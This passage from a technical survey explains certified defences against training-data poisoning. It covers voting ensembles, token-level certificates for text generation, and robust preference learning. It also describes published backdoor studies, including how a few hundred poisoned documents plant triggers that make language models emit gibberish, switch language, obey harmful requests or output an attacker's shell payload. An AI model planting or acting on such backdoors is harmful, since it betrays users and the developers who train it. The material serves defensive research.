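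A small C makes the certificate easy to compute and makes the model more robust by limiting the influence of each label. The model then can't fit the data as closely, though its accuracy remained competitive in tests on CIFAR-10. Like the earlier label-flipping certificates, these certificates hold only if the attacker can't change the images.

### From infinite width to real networks

These certificates are exact for the kernel machine, which matches a network only in the limit of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a proof that a finite network's outputs differ from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the network's narrowest layer. The probability that this bound holds quickly approaches 1 as w grows. Widening the narrowest layer from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons shrinks the bound only by a factor of about six.

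To transfer a certificate to a particular network, one would have to show that this difference is smaller than the margin left after the worst attack. Suppose the kernel machine's score for "spam" falls from 0.5 to 0.01 after the worst set of 50 flips. The email is still certified as spam, but a finite network whose score differs by 0.02 might classify it as legitimate. An attack can also succeed on the kernel machine but fail on the network. Without a value for the constant, the infinite-width result is good evidence about very wide networks but not a proof about any particular one.

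## Language models and human feedback

Developers train a large language model in two stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in either. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from websites that strangers can edit. Fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and people's judgements of which answers are better.

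### A few hundred documents

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text for an attacker to supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount for a given computing budget. The other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice that amount.

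The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

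Because producing gibberish is a crude goal, Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. They planted it by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The number also mattered more than the percentage when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

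They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) measures this in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor makes a model output an attacker's payload when someone asks for a shell command. With one type of poison, the backdoor in the largest model worked 1.1% of the time after pretraining, 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 12.5% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The last figure is uncertain, with a reported range of 1.9% to 22.4%. In the smallest model, the rate stayed between about 1% and 3%. Still, fine-tuning can evidently leave a backdoor in place and may even make it more effective.

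### Guarantees stated as a fraction

If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, the fraction of poisoned documents that ordinary training can tolerate shrinks towards zero as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Under the spare-capacity account of backdoors, another reason is that the extra clean text almost never contains the trigger.

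A guarantee that tolerates a fixed fraction of poisoned data covers more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. If 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each, a tolerance of 0.01% covers 26,000 documents, about a hundred times as many as this attack needs. But a model with the gibberish backdoor can still satisfy an accuracy guarantee, because it writes normally unless the trigger appears in its input.

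Pointwise certificates cover inputs with triggers, and the voting certificate is the obvious one to try. To certify a prediction against k = 250 inserted documents, the winner needs a lead of 2k + 1 = 501 votes. That takes at least 501 separately trained models if the vote is unanimous, and at least 835 if it splits 80% to 20%.

Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. Each base model would write far worse than a single model trained on all the tokens.

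The calculation assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a base model, but 100 documents failed to plant the backdoor in any model that Souly and colleagues trained. If an attacker needed more than 100 documents for each base model, 250 could control at most two. A small ensemble might therefore resist the attack in practice, but this isn't proven, because a better attack could need fewer documents. A white-box certificate could in principle prove that an attacker needs more than one document per model, but none yet gives tight bounds for large networks of finite width.

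### Why text is harder to certify than labels

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose an assistant would normally write "Pay £40 to Anna", and a vote among base models certifies the amount. The certificate applies only if every base model has already written "Pay £". If an attacker changes the first word to "Send", the models continue from different text and the certificate for the amount no longer applies.

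Voting on whole answers avoids this problem, but most votes would have no clear winner. Base models would rarely produce exactly the same words, even when their answers agree in substance. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token in turn. Each winning token is added to the answer, and all the models continue from the same text. The ordinary voting certificate then applies to each token as long as the earlier ones can't change. If the first three tokens have certified radii of 9, 4 and 6, all three are safe against up to four changes to the training data.

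Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no attack within the budget can change any token. Stability is often stricter than necessary. Suppose an assistant recommends cleaning a worktop with bleach and water. An attack that changes its first word from "You" to "To" breaks stability but harms nobody, whereas one that replaces "water" with "ammonia" could poison the user, because bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas. The second property, validity, means that no attack within the budget can make the model produce a particular harmful output.

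### Counting the votes a harmful word needs

Validity is easier to certify because the attacker must make one specific token, the target, win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), computes the minimum number of base models that the attacker would have to control. The attacker's best strategy is to take votes from whichever token is leading and give them to the target.

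Suppose 19 base models vote on the word after "bleach and".

| | water | soap | detergent | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| After 4 changes | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| After 6 changes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The attacker first takes four votes from "water", which ties it with "soap". He then takes one from each, and "ammonia" wins with six. Five changes would not be enough, so the answer is valid against five. "Water" leads "soap" by only four votes, so stability holds against one change.

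The paper's printed formula gives the target's final number of votes, which equals the number of changes only if the target starts with none. If "water" had 10 votes and "ammonia" already had 5, three changes would be enough, but the formula gives 8. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity figures below are too high, especially for harmful words that several base models would have chosen anyway.

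To check a whole harmful phrase, the method gives the models the first part of the phrase and calculates how many changes would make them continue it, then repeats this for every token. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest of these numbers, which is cautious because an attacker who wants the models to produce the whole phrase has to win every vote.

### Phrases and conversations

Voting on every token is slow, because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. They can instead vote on phrases of, say, five tokens. The same certificates apply if each possible phrase is treated as one label, and checking a harmful answer takes a fifth as many rounds of voting. The models agree less often on longer phrases. In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens. Later phrases were harder to change than early ones, because the models tended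 to converge on the same stock refusals.

An attacker may also need to succeed several times. If a user asks "Are you sure?" after receiving dangerous advice, the attack fails unless the model repeats the advice. Suppose five base models answer three questions, and each question gets three safe votes and two harmful ones.

| Question | Models voting for the safe answer |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 |
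| Second | 3, 4, 5 |
| Third | 1, 2, 4 |

An attacker who captures one model can change the answer to any one of the three questions, so no answer has a certificate on its own. But no model is in all three safe majorities, so capturing one model can't change all three answers. Capturing model 3, for example, changes the first two answers but not the third. For larger cases, Ghitu and Wicker use mixed-integer programming to find how many answers an attacker with a given budget could change at once. This collective certificate guarantees that a certain number of answers stay safe, but it doesn't identify which ones.

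### Results for tool calls and preference training

The largest test concerned an assistant that calls external tools, such as a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test request, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid call. An ensemble of 500 models can certify at most about 250 such changes. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so 249 changes correspond to about 124 replacements.

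The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the ensemble with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models in parallel would reduce the time but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the rest of their computation, which made answers about six times faster. It also lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes to 163.

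The preference-training data was Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, divided into only 20 groups. This table gives the average number of tokens certified, with the range across three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Certificate | 1 changed example | 9 changed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 5.8 to 6.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Stability, run-off vote | 8.0 to 8.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
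| Validity, each prompt separately | 20.5 to 25.4 | 8.2 to 9.2 |
| Validity, 100 prompts together | 25.6 to 26.6 | 21.2 to 22.9 |

The eight-token stability result therefore needs run-off voting and holds against a single changed example. The last row comes from batches of 100 prompts rather than real conversations, so it applies to an attacker who wants to change many answers at once. For an attacker targeting a single prompt, only the weaker guarantee in the row above applies.

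Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. The evidence is weak because the two experiments used different tasks and different numbers of base models. The number of models matters because with 20, an attacker never needs to change more than about ten examples, however the models were trained.

They also ran a real attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". In the worst cases, the attack succeeded 40% to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the ensemble. No certificate covers this result, since 10% of the data is enough to poison every group. Each base model trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of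 the improvement may come from the base models learning less of everything, including the poison.

None of these certificates covers pretraining data. All 500 tool-calling models started as copies of the same pretrained model. If that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and the ensemble might vote unanimously for the attacker's output. The certificate would still be correct, because it guarantees only that changes to the fine-tuning data couldn't alter the result. To cover pretraining, a defender would have to pretrain every base model separately, which would mean returning to the 501 small models.

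### Attackers who watch the model learn

Companies often keep updating a model with feedback from its users. A hostile user can see how the model responds and choose their next feedback accordingly. Bose and colleagues bound such an attacker's long-run average gain by choosing a function λ of the model, as described earlier. Mean estimation is one example.

Suppose honest readings have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner moves its estimate θ a tenth of the way towards each new reading. Each reading comes from the attacker with probability 5%, and he can send any value from −10 to 10. Without an attack, the average squared error is about 0.05. If he always sends 10, the error rises to 0.55. He can raise it further by watching the estimate and sending 10 when it is positive and −10 when it is negative, which always pushes it away from the true mean.

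To limit every possible strategy, take λ(θ) = 7.3θ². For a positive θ and the worst reading the attacker can send, the quantity to maximise is

θ² + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ) = 0.434 + 0.657θ − 0.387θ²,

where θ′ is the estimate after the next reading. This never exceeds 0.71, and negative estimates give the same limit by symmetry. No attacker can therefore keep the average squared error above 0.71, however cleverly he adapts. He could still cause a larger error for a short time.

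If the learner moves only a hundredth of the way each time, a different λ lowers the bound to 0.30, but the learner follows real changes more slowly. Slower learning can't bring the worst error below 0.25, because an attacker who always sends 10 shifts the average estimate by 0.5 at any speed.

Bose and colleagues choose a learner's settings by minimising its ordinary error plus a multiple of this bound. Computing the bound requires the distribution of honest data, so they tune the settings on similar tasks where the data are known. In 20-dimensional experiments on estimating means, their defence added random noise to each update, with more noise in some directions than others. They report much lower errors under attack with the defence than without it. It isn't clear why the noise helped, since in the one-dimensional example it could only raise the worst-case error.

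For image classification, Bose and colleagues tuned linear classifiers on some pairs of digits and tested them on another pair, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the bound allowed. They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate answers for helpfulness and correctness. They trained a linear model to predict the ratings from features extracted by an existing language model. Badly chosen settings left the linear model open to attack, and the bounds identified these settings in advance. They leave deep networks to future work.

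### Comparisons flipped at random

Much human feedback consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual theory assumes that each answer has a hidden reward and that the probability of preferring one answer to the other is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Developers can train a separate reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

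Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each comparison is reversed with a known probability η below one half. They replace the loss on each observed comparison with

[(1 − η) × (loss as observed) − η × (loss if reversed)] / (1 − 2η).

Suppose the model gives the truly better answer an 80% chance of winning. The ordinary loss is then 0.22 for a correct comparison and 1.61 for a reversed one. At η = 20%, the new loss is −0.24 for a correct comparison and 2.07 for a reversed one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data, so the effect of the flips cancels out with enough comparisons.

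They prove that the error of the trained model is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. To reach the same accuracy as with clean data, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at η = 40%. Diochnos's bound for random label errors contains the same factor. The result requires that the model's log-probabilities be linear in fixed features and that the starting model's answers vary in every direction of those features. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

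Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone. They randomly reversed 40% of 10,000 training comparisons, then used a separate classifier to score the finished reviews. Their method had a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean comparisons. On the noisy data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, and a popular remedy that mixes the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other scored 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model, the same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

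This protects against careless annotators, but an attacker doesn't flip comparisons at random. If 1% of the comparisons concern one medicine and the attacker reverses all of them, the flip rate is 100% on that topic and zero elsewhere. A correction for η = 1% would hardly change what the model learns about the medicine. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss for flip rates that differ from one comparison to another.

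### Comparisons chosen by an attacker

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow an attacker to inspect all the comparisons and alter any fraction η of them, including both answers and preferences. They call this Huber contamination, but it corresponds to strong contamination.

In its simplest form, the method first looks for outliers among the features of the compared answers, using a robust estimate of their covariance. It then fits a reward model the way TRIM fits a regression, repeatedly refitting to the fraction 1 − η of comparisons that the current model explains best. Finally, it uses an existing reinforcement-learning method that tolerates corrupted data to look for behaviour that earns a high reward under this model.

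The first guarantee makes the strongest assumption, that the data vary enough in every direction of the features. The loss in total reward is then nearly proportional to η. Mandal and colleagues also give guarantees that require the data to cover only the kinds of behaviour the learner should end up with. The algorithms for these keep all the reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, and choose behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of them. The loss is of order √η or η^(1/4), depending on how coverage is defined. At η = 1%, these are 0.1 and 0.32, compared with 0.01 for the first guarantee.

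The other factors in the bounds are large. With H decisions in a row and d features, the √η bound is of order H²d^(3/2)√η, and the highest possible total reward is of order H√d. Ignoring constants, the bound is informative only if η is below 1/(Hd)². This threshold is one comparison in 10,000 for ten decisions and ten features, and one in ten billion for a 100-token answer and 1,000 features.

The theory also requires rewards and the effects of actions to be linear in known features, and Mandal and colleagues ran simulations only in a grid world. They describe an experiment on fine-tuning a language model as interesting but challenging future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this research to several interacting agents, again under the linear assumption. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human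 Feedback* (2026) studies learners that are sensitive to risk, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies feedback from several unreliable sources.
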